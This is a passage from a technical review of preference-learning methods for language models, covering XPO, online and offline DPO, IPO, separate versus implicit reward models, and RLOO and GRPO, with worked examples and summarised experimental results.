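The number of samples XPO needs depends on the coverage of the best possible sampler, not of the reference policy. In the example, this coverage coefficient is at most 2, because no policy can give a response more than twice as often as a sampler that picks each of the two responses half the time.

The experimental support is thin. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and iterative DPO without the bonus scored 27.3%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that different random seeds can change such win rates by 3 or 4 points. They also turned the bonus off in the third round and drew both responses from the current policy, although according to their analysis this kind of sampling can fail to explore.

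Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found that optimistic methods can waste comparisons too. If both responses come from the current policy, an optimistic learner may keep comparing two untried responses with each other and never with a familiar one, which would show how good either is. If one comes from the reference policy, as in XPO, it may be too poor for the comparison to be informative. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and two rare responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Both beat the common response more than 99.9% of the time, so those comparisons hardly distinguish them, but the better one would win 88% of direct comparisons between the two. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, which improves during training. They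 prove that this avoids needing exponentially many comparisons, but only for a single prompt with a finite list of responses.

### Random selection as a baseline

A more common idea is to generate many responses and label only the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in online DPO on four models with at most 7 billion parameters. It compared choosing pairs at random with an active method that chose the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The labellers ranged from a weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5.

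Active selection did not consistently raise win rates, and it made each cycle of selection and training about 20 times slower. Its clearest benefit was stability. On the harmlessness task, some Gemma-2B runs with random pairs collapsed, which lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the labeller. With active selection, its scores barely changed. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs. Singhal and colleagues, and Ye and Benton, had also found that careful selection mattered little.

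This does not refute the case for exploration, because active selection chooses among responses that the policy has already written, while XPO is meant to find good responses that it would almost never write. Oh and colleagues also tried only one selection rule, which prefers large gaps and so favours pairs that the policy already separates confidently. Still, their results suggest that ordinary alignment tasks seldom resemble Xie and colleagues' example. The theory also predicts little need for a bonus when the reference policy writes good responses reasonably often. Tajwar and colleagues saw a similar pattern when the best response lengths were already common.

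### Labels from the true preference distribution

The guarantees for on-policy DPO, XPO, and Li and Yan's method all assume that every new label comes from the true preference distribution. In practice, the labels usually come from a fixed reward model or an AI judge. Kim and colleagues note that the policy then converges to the labeller's preferences, and better coverage only speeds up that convergence.

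A small error in the labels can considerably change the policy that training converges to. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, people prefer the better response 62% of the time. Suppose the reward model estimates the gap at 0.2 instead of 0.5, so that the better response is labelled as preferred only 55% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under these labels gives the better response a probability of 7% instead of 60%. Such errors are most likely for rare responses, which is also where fresh sampling is supposed to help most. Many implementations also always label the higher-scoring response as chosen, whereas the proofs assume it is rejected as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

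Song and colleagues' result for RLHF is closer to practice. It assumes a fixed reward model that is accurate on average on the reference policy's responses, and the coverage coefficient limits how much the reward model's errors can grow on the new policy's responses. Fresh samples add no information about what people prefer, but they improve the guarantee by keeping the policy to responses about which the old comparisons are still informative.

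## Separate reward model or implicit reward, with sampling held fixed (2024 to 2026)

Song and colleagues' guarantee depends on how much a reward model can learn from old comparisons. DPO's implicit reward learns from the same comparisons, so a separate reward model is worth training only if it learns more from them than the policy does.

| | Stored responses | Responses sampled from the policy |
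|---|---|---|
| **Implicit reward** | DPO | DICE |
| **Separate reward model** | reward-model distillation | iterative DPO with a reward model; PPO |

In 2024, Fisch and colleagues proposed reward-model distillation, which applies reward distillation to stored responses and so needs no samples from the policy.

Comparisons within one row change only the sampling. Tang and colleagues' shuffled run and Tajwar and colleagues' tests with stale samples both stayed in the bottom row, and fresh samples helped on most tasks. Fewer comparisons stay within one column and change only the reward. Chen and colleagues found that DICE's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often than two separate reward models did, though on pairs that favoured it. Singhal and colleagues found that a second DPO model, trained only on reliable labels, labelled new responses about as well as a conventional reward model.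 Comparisons of offline DPO with PPO change both the reward and the sampling.

### Why a reward model should add nothing

Swamy and colleagues began with the puzzle that, in theory, RLHF should do no better than offline DPO and might do worse. A reward model learns about people's preferences only from the preference data and the pretrained network it started from, and offline DPO has both. Sampling from the policy adds no information about preferences either, because the reward model supplies the labels. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise: processing data can lose information about its source but cannot create any.

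Their equivalence theorem makes the same point about the resulting policies. Under its ideal conditions (exact optimisation, an equally expressive reward model and policy, and an optimum within the policy's reach), the proof takes three steps:

1. RLHF's reward model and DPO minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same reward $\hat r$.
2. RLHF next maximises $\hat r$ minus the KL penalty. By the algebra of DPO's derivation, this is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, where $\hat\pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$.
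3. The policy whose implicit reward is $\hat r$ is $\hat\pi$ itself, so $\hat\pi$ is also DPO's solution. The policy class contains it, so the smallest possible KL divergence is zero and RLHF returns the same policy.

The assumption that the two are equally expressive is plausible, since a reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a different last layer.

### The summarisation experiments

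Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce the theorem's conditions on Reddit summaries. They used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and the DPO loss in every arm, so a policy gradient could not explain any difference. In the offline arm, DPO trained for one pass over about 93,000 human comparisons. The reward model started from the same supervised model as offline DPO and trained on the same comparisons, with one added linear layer. In the other arm, a policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst with the same settings. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries on 600 prompts, and each figure averages three runs.

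| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | |
| DPO on the supervised model's samples, with reward-model labels | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on its own samples, with reward-model labels | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training does not explain the gap, because the second and fourth rows used the same number of updates, as did the third and fifth. Biases in GPT-4o's judgments do not seem to explain it either, because Swamy and colleagues found that the extra round also improved a combined measure of how well the policy fits the human preferences and how close it stays to the reference policy.

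They call the last two rows "online DPO", but they sampled only once per run, before training on the samples began. By the definition used here, the fourth row is offline, and it closely resembles Liu and colleagues' intermediate model, which trained on reference-policy samples with reward-model labels. Its 6-point advantage over offline DPO therefore does not come from refreshing the sampler. In the fourth row, the responses came from the starting policy, the reward model labelled them, and each training pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of 25 candidates. Any of these changes could have helped, so this comparison is diagonal too. At 2.8 billion parameters, sampling from the improved policy gave no further gain, though a difference of 1.4 points is within the noise for 600 prompts.

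### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues concluded that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reject this on the information-theoretic grounds already given, without an experiment, and this is their least convincing rejection. The data-processing inequality limits what an ideal learner could extract from data, but it does not determine how much a model will improve in a limited number of gradient steps. Tang and colleagues' shuffled run contained the same pairs and labels as their online run and still did worse on three of four tasks. Swamy and colleagues reply that optimisation is equally imperfect in both arms of their own experiment, but the same optimiser can make more progress on some data than on others.

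Song and colleagues explained the gap by arguing that offline DPO cannot control the KL divergence outside its data. Swamy and colleagues accept this as only part of the explanation. They point out that adding a KL penalty to DPO does not close the gap, that some methods do well without a reference policy, and that both arms of their experiment used the same form of regularisation.

Another possibility is that redundant samples make a solution easier to find, just as a Sudoku is quicker to solve with extra numbers filled in, even if the original numbers already determine the answer. If so, adding samples should improve results further. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. These results show that the benefit had levelled off, but not whether the original samples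 had helped in this way.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data, since the human comparisons covered summaries from many different models. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced those comparisons with a narrower set, in which the supervised model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the better one. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO on these pairs reached a win rate of 56.8%. They then trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to label new samples for DPO. When the offline DPO policy wrote the samples and training continued from that policy, the win rate was 65.2%, a gain of 8.4 points compared with 9.6 in the main experiment. Swamy and colleagues took the large remaining gain as evidence that variety in the data was not the main cause. When the supervised model wrote the samples, the win rate was 58.8%, a gain of only 2.0 points compared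 with 6.4 in the main experiment. They had expected this larger drop, because the reward model was only relabelling the kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already judged.

This experiment also comes closest to separating the reward from the sampling. The runs that scored 56.8% and 58.8% both trained on the supervised model's own summaries. They differed in the labeller and in how many candidates it chose from, and together these changes added 2 points. Applying the same reward model to summaries from an improved policy added another 6.4 points. That run had twice as much training, but a second pass over old pairs had added only 2.5 points in the main experiment. New samples from a better policy therefore seem to have mattered more here than the choice of labeller for the old ones. Swamy and colleagues did not test whether the DPO policy could have labelled its new samples equally well with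 its implicit reward.

The fifth explanation is that a separate reward model generalises better than an implicit one. Here they did vary only the reward, comparing a conventional reward model with DPO's implicit reward and a "local" reward, which drops the reference term and uses only the response's log probability under the policy. All three learned from the same human comparisons. The table shows the likelihood each assigned to people's choices on unseen pairs, where guessing would score 0.5.

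| Reward | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Local reward | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

These figures may exaggerate the difference. Likelihood depends on a model's confidence as well as on whether it ranks the pair correctly, and Swamy and colleagues trained the separate reward model with a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's. They chose DPO's lower rate because it produced better policies, but it may not be the best rate for learning to rank pairs.

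Best-of-$N$ selection avoids the problem of confidence because it uses only the ranking. Each reward ranked up to 25 summaries from the same policy, and GPT-4o judged the top-ranked ones. With enough candidates, the separate reward model selected the best summaries, followed by the local reward and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same for both model sizes and for samples from both the supervised and the DPO policy. DPO's implicit reward still selected summaries better than the DPO policy's average, which supports the idea behind DICE, but the separate model's selections were clearly better.

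Swamy and colleagues could not reject this explanation, but they considered it incomplete because it does not account for why two nearly identical networks would differ after training on the same data.

### The generation-verification gap

Their own answer is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, a difference called a generation-verification gap. Neural networks also tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even if they can express both. A reward model trained on limited data will therefore tend towards a simple reward function, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for it. Together, the two stages search only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies.

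Swamy and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training restricted to this smaller set of policies would find the same policy as RLHF, provided the policy network can express every policy in the set. But they know of no way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model and then optimising against it.

A policy can be more complicated than its reward because it writes one token at a time. The optimal probability of each token depends on the rewards of everything that could follow it. For an unfinished response $s$, define

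$$q^*(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the reference policy's ways of completing it. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by $\exp(q^*/\beta)$ for the response that includes that token, then rescales.

Suppose a response has two words, and its reward is 1 if the second word is "good", regardless of the first. The reference policy writes a good second word 90% of the time after first word A and 10% of the time after first word B. At $\beta = 0.5$, $q^*$ is 0.95 for A and 0.25 for B, so the optimal policy raises the odds of A against B by a factor of about 4. A reward model only has to learn which second words are good, while the policy also has to learn how often each first word leads to one.

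Best-of-$N$ selection provided some evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. With a generator of either 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters, reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters picked about equally good summaries. Using the larger generator improved the results.

### Tasks where judging is no easier than writing

If the explanation is right, the advantage of a separate reward model should disappear when the reward is as complicated as the policy. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

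They first made writing easier by limiting summaries to two words, with GPT-4o supplying the preferences. The supervised model won 6.3% of comparisons, the offline DPO model won 21.9%, and the model trained for a further round with a reward model won 23.2%. That round added 1.3 points, whereas the same kind of round had added almost 10 for full summaries.

They then made judging harder by rewarding word overlap with a hidden human-written summary, measured by ROUGE-L. To judge accurately, a reward model would have to infer the hidden summary, and a model that could do that could also write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further round with a reward model 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO 0.358.

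Both results match the prediction, but they could also have other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so the old pairs may already have covered the useful ones. The policy also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours its most likely outputs, so many of the 25 candidates were probably identical. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to what it was supposed to reward, so it may have been a poor labeller. That would make new samples useless regardless of how hard the summaries were to write.

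The explanation also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited human data, because enough comparisons would determine the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues could only test this by reducing the data, and the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset. They suggest that learning to summarise directly from comparisons would take far more of them than the dataset contains.

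They fairly describe the generation-verification gap as the explanation with the least evidence against it. It explains why a separate reward model might learn more from the same comparisons, but all the experiments concern summaries of Reddit posts.

### Judging without being able to write

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already argued that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than a conventional reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise treats weaker generalisation as a trade-off for DPO's simplicity. The cause was less clear, and Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, disputed one explanation, that an implicit reward is worse because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

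They proved that it does not have to. Suppose every response is either correct or incorrect, and the implicit reward scores every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$. This is possible even if the policy's chance of writing a correct response satisfies

$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a policy that judges perfectly may still need about 45 million attempts to produce one.

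Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to tell valid routes from invalid ones. On unseen networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and a separate reward model 98.0%, but the policy behind the implicit reward could not write any valid routes.

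This refutes the simple version of the argument, that a policy must be able to write in order to judge. It is weaker evidence against Swamy and colleagues' version, which concerns how many comparisons a policy needs, because both of Razin and colleagues' models had enough data to fit the task almost perfectly. Still, writing is clearly much harder than judging in this task, and the implicit reward has no disadvantage.

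### Dependence on exact wording

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on particular tokens. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. If training changes only the last layer, one step on a preference pair changes the score of another response, $\bar y$, in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l}\big\rangle$$

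where $h$ is the representation of a prompt with its response. The score rises if $\bar y$ resembles the chosen response more than the rejected one. These representations capture a good deal of meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer tends to gain along with the original.

An implicit reward depends on token probabilities, which must sum to one, so raising one lowers others. Suppose the policy gives the one-word answers "yes", "sure", "no" and "never" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Training it to prefer "yes" to "no" raises the last layer's score for "yes" and lowers its score for "no", while the scores for "sure" and "never" stay the same. When the scores are converted to probabilities, the log probabilities of "sure" and "never" fall by the same amount. The implicit reward now ranks "yes" above "no" but still ranks "sure" and "never" equally.

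Razin and colleagues prove this in general for one-token answers when the internal representations are fixed. The implicit reward ranks answers made of unseen tokens correctly exactly half the time, however long training lasts. A separate reward model can rank these answers correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

With longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues trained four small language models to prefer agreement to disagreement with a statement, using four hand-written answers of each kind. Both types of reward ranked these answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the separate reward model was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, because raising the probability of one way of agreeing had lowered the probability of the others.

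The effect is smaller with ordinary data, but in the same direction. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then tested them on ordinary test responses, paraphrases, and French and Spanish translations. Separate reward models were consistently more accurate on the ordinary responses and usually more accurate on the paraphrases and translations. On mathematics and code, the implicit rewards did as well or better. The survey's conclusion about DPO's generalisation is therefore too broad, since the disadvantage appears mainly when the wording changes and the subject stays the same.

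In online training, the prompts are often familiar but the policy's phrasing moves away from the old preference pairs, so a separate reward model should have the advantage. DICE may partly avoid this problem because its starting policy is the same model whose probabilities define the reward, so the new responses are in wording the model already uses.

### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

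The equivalence theorem assumes that both networks can express the right answer. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, study cases where one or both cannot. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measure each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
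|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | either can win |

The lower-left case includes Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example, where DPO ended with a worse policy than RLHF would have found. Shi and colleagues prove that fresh samples do not always help by constructing a case in which online DPO ends with the same inferior policy as offline DPO, even with a sampler designed to make its updates resemble those of RLHF.

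In the lower-right case, if the reward model and the policy can express the same inadequate set of reward functions, RLHF and offline DPO tie, but online DPO can beat both. No function in the set fits every response, so the outcome depends on which responses the fit favours. RLHF's reward model fits the reference policy's responses best, whereas online DPO concentrates on the current policy's responses. However, the labels in this result come from the true preferences, so online DPO receives new information, which it did not in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. RLHF might gain as much from retraining its reward model on the same labels.

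Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2-large, weakening the policy or the reward model by freezing some of its layers. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, but lost when only the reward model was weak and when both were. They attribute the last result to their reward model being weaker than their policy.

They also studied what happens when data are limited but both networks are adequate. Their example has two-token responses described by $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward of the first token. A reward model can exploit the fact that most features do not matter. The policy cannot, because $q^*$ for the first token also depends on how the reference policy continues, and that can involve every feature. With $n$ comparisons, the squared errors are at best about

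$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

When only 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about 14 times that of a separate reward model, ignoring constants. This makes precise the claim that rewards are easier to learn than policies.

The proof supports less than this ratio suggests. The reward model reaches the smaller error only with a method that searches for the few relevant features, which is impractical when there are many features. For a practical method, Shi and colleagues guarantee an error of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. Their lower limit on DPO's error applies only once $n$ is at least about $d^2$, or a million comparisons in this example. At that point the practical guarantee is about 0.008 and DPO's error about 0.001, so the theorem does not show that practical reward learning is more accurate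 than DPO. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method. The experiments are more persuasive. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate GPT-2 reward model learned preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, and its advantage grew as the data became scarcer.

Shi and colleagues use their four cases to interpret several earlier experiments, not always convincingly. They say DPO beat PPO on Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment task because the reward model was weak, but DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the true reward. They also cite Swamy and colleagues' ROUGE-L result as a case where the policy is inadequate and fresh samples cannot improve it. Swamy and colleagues had attributed the same result to the difficulty of judging, and the experiment is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

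### What a new pair is worth

The value of new samples depends directly on the labeller. Suppose response $y_1$ is truly better than $y_2$, and the labeller recognises this with probability $q$. At the start of a round, when the policy and the reference policy are identical, the average DPO update is proportional to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(2q-1)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

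Sampling determines the term in square brackets, and the labeller determines $2q-1$. The two are multiplied, so how much each one helps depends on the other. If both responses are identical, the bracketed term is zero and the policy learns nothing, even with a perfect labeller. The same happens if the labeller is guessing, because $2q-1$ is then zero however fresh the samples are. Singhal and colleagues' fixed reward model was close to guessing on some tasks.

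Between these extremes, modest differences in accuracy matter. In Chen and colleagues' test, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, while a reward model trained on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time. If GPT-4o was right, $2q-1$ was 0.40 for the implicit reward and 0.25 for the reward model, so each label from the implicit reward was worth about 60% more. On Razin and colleagues' paraphrases, the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time, so it would have pushed the policy strongly in the wrong direction.

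The same relation helps explain why Guo and colleagues' online DPO lost to offline DPO on summaries when its judge was no larger than the policy. The offline pairs were older, but people had labelled them. Accuracy alone can still be misleading, because the formula assumes that errors are unrelated to features the responses share. A labeller that is right 70% of the time but usually errs in favour of the longer answer also trains the policy to write longer answers, and fresh samples give the labeller more opportunities to do so.

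## Online DPO compared with policy-gradient reinforcement learning (2024 to 2026)

The formula for the value of a new pair of responses applies to responses from any source. When the current policy generates both responses, averaging the formula over all the pairs the policy could generate gives a policy-gradient step, the one component of RLHF that the variants of DPO did not appear to restore.

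### How the weights affect the loss

The policy's weights $\theta$ can change the average loss in two ways, by changing which responses the policy writes and by changing the loss on a given pair. As Guo and colleagues point out, $\theta$ enters only the sampling in RLHF and only the loss in offline DPO, but it enters both in online DPO. Write $g(y)$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. The full gradient of the average loss $\ell$ is then

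$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(y_1,y_2)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y_1,y_2)\,\big(g(y_1)+g(y_2)\big)\big]$$

Guo and colleagues treat each labelled pair as fixed data, so they keep the left-hand term and block the other. The blocked term would train the policy to generate pairs with a low loss, which are pairs that its implicit reward already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Generating more of these pairs does not make the answers better.

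A short calculation shows that online DPO can produce the same update as a policy gradient, even though it looks like supervised learning on a dataset that changes during training. It looks that way because it does not differentiate through the sampling, which is where RLHF's gradient comes from.

### The first step

Suppose the policy and the reference policy are identical, as at the start of training, and the policy samples two responses $y$ and $y'$ independently. The labeller prefers $y$ with probability $p(y\succ y')$.

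1. By the formula for what a new pair is worth, the average step on the pair is $\frac{\beta}{2}\big(2p(y\succ y')-1\big)\big(g(y)-g(y')\big)$.
2. Swapping the names of the two responses reverses the sign of both brackets. The two responses therefore contribute equally on average, and the step becomes $\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2p(y\succ y')-1)\,g(y)\big]$.
3. The $-1$ has no effect on the average, because the average of $g(y)$ over the policy's own responses is zero, as in the proof about SPIN.

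What remains is

$$2\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[p(y\succ y')\,g(y)\big] = 2\beta\;\nabla_\theta \Pr_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y'\sim\bar\pi}\big[y\succ y'\big]$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a frozen copy of the current policy. This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, with the probability of beating the frozen copy as the reward. The KL penalty is missing only because its gradient is zero when the policy and the reference policy are the same. Lanchantin and colleagues note that DPO has no guarantee linking a lower loss to a higher reward. The calculation provides a limited one, since a small enough first step raises the average win rate.

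Calandriello, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind derived the gradient for later steps in an appendix to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. If the responses still come from the current policy, the average step is

$$2\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(p(y\succ y') - \sigma(m)\big)\,g(y)\Big]$$

where $m$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of $y$ and $y'$. The term $\sigma(m)$ is the win rate that the implicit reward predicts, so online DPO reinforces a response to the extent that it wins more often than predicted.

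For small margins, $\sigma(m)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{m}{4}$. Substituting this gives, approximately,

$$2\beta\;\nabla_\theta\Big(\Pr\big[y\succ y'\big] - \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

As long as the policy stays near its reference, online DPO is a policy gradient on the win rate with a weak KL penalty.

### Where the updates differ

The approximation fails as the margin grows. On a pair that always gets the same label, DPO's weight $\sigma(-m)$ falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. A policy gradient has no such built-in decline and keeps reinforcing a better-than-average response until the KL penalty balances the gain or the response becomes typical of the policy.

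Using win rates instead of rewards can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the policy writes responses that score 0, 1 and 10, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average score is 1.6, so a policy gradient on the score makes the middle response less likely. But that response wins 60% of comparisons with the policy's own output, counting ties as half a win, so online DPO makes it more likely. Which update is better depends on whether the score of 10 is meaningful or an error in the reward model.

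Pairing the best of $K$ responses with the worst changes the average update too. If a response scores higher than a share $u$ of what the policy writes, and there are no ties, the average first step is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[K\big(u^{K-1} - (1-u)^{K-1}\big)\,g(y)\Big]$$

With $K=2$ this is the win-rate gradient again, and a response at the 95th percentile gets 1.8 times the push of one at the 75th. With $K=8$ the ratio is 5.2, and responses near the middle get almost no push. The step is still a policy gradient, but for a different reward, which depends mostly on whether a response is among the very best or worst.

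### What online IPO and online DPO converge to

For IPO, the loss with a fixed target margin, the match with a policy gradient continues past the first step. Calandriello and colleagues proved that the average online IPO update always points in the same direction as the update from *self-play*, in which a policy follows the gradient of its payoff against a copy of itself. The payoff is the policy's probability of winning, minus its own KL penalty, plus its opponent's. Because IPO's loss is squared, the margin enters its gradient linearly, as the KL penalty enters a policy gradient, whereas in DPO the margin passes through $\sigma$.

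Online IPO therefore settles at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. The policy at this equilibrium satisfies IPO's closed-form solution with itself as the opponent, $\mu = \pi$. The related algorithm Nash-MD can also sample its opponent from a mixture of the current and reference policies. Calandriello and colleagues showed that online IPO matches Nash-MD without mixing. They also proposed a variant of IPO that ends at the same point as Nash-MD with mixing, although the two methods' gradients differ before they reach it.

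Online DPO has a different goal. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the standard RLHF solution is one of its stationary points. Suppose people prefer one of two responses 75% of the time, the reference policy produces both equally often, and $\beta$ and $\tau$ are both 0.5. Online DPO then converges to a 90% probability for the preferred response, and online IPO to 62%. When preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* shows that DPO with a fixed sampler still has a single optimum, but generally no closed form for it. At that optimum, each response's predicted win rate against the sampler matches its actual win rate, so changing the sampler can change the optimum.

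Calandriello and colleagues also used several online methods to train a 770-million-parameter policy to summarise news articles. A 3-billion-parameter preference model labelled the pairs for IPO, DPO and Nash-MD. The reinforcement-learning baseline used a policy gradient with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which scored one summary at a time. PaLM 2 compared the resulting summaries.

| Method | Estimator | Labeller | Win rate against the RL baseline |
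|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | loss on pairs | preference model | 79.1% |
| Online DPO | loss on pairs | preference model | 72.7% |
| Nash-MD | policy gradient | preference model | 72.9% |

Online DPO also performed about as well as Nash-MD in a direct comparison, winning 52% of the time. Since Nash-MD uses a policy gradient, the policy-gradient estimator does not explain why the RL baseline lost. The baseline's labeller and tuning are likelier causes. Calandriello and colleagues chose the baseline from six runs after 10,000 updates, but searched checkpoints up to 30,000 updates for the other methods.

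The best value of $\tau$ was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. Near the reference policy, DPO's KL penalty is a quarter as strong as IPO's at the same $\tau$, so the gradients would predict a ratio of about 4. The experiment covered only five values of $\tau$, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

### Reinforcement learning without a value function

While online versions of DPO were bringing back on-policy sampling and a reward model, reinforcement learning for language models was becoming simpler. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods without PPO's computationally demanding value function became increasingly popular. One is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models in 2024. It samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each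 response's reward.

GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also rescales the rewards. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, each response has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

GRPO then maximises the same clipped objective as PPO:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

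Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it has left the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. If training makes only one update per batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

Suppose a checker scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy.

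With two responses per prompt, all these methods change the policy in proportion to $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$ and differ only in the weight they give it. The table leaves out clipping, GRPO's division by length and any separate KL penalty. $h$ is the difference between the two log ratios, so $m = \beta h$.

| Method | Weight on the pair | As the policy learns the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ | falls towards zero |
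| Online IPO | $\frac{1}{\tau} - 2h$ | falls to zero, then reverses |
| RLOO, two responses | $\frac{1}{2}(r_w - r_l)$ | stays the same |
| GRPO, two responses | $\frac{1}{2}$ | stays the same |

With two responses per prompt, RLOO uses the size of the reward gap, but DPO and GRPO discard it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for two responses is exactly half the gap, so its advantages are always +1 and −1. In larger groups, GRPO does use the size of the gap.

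### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* that GRPO works because it contrasts right answers with wrong ones. The usual explanation is that a large group of answers gives an accurate estimate of the average reward. If Wu and colleagues are right, two answers per prompt should be enough.

For right-or-wrong rewards, let $\hat a$ be the share of right answers in the group, and $\bar g^+$ and $\bar g^-$ the average gradients of the right and wrong answers. Without clipping or division by length, the GRPO update is

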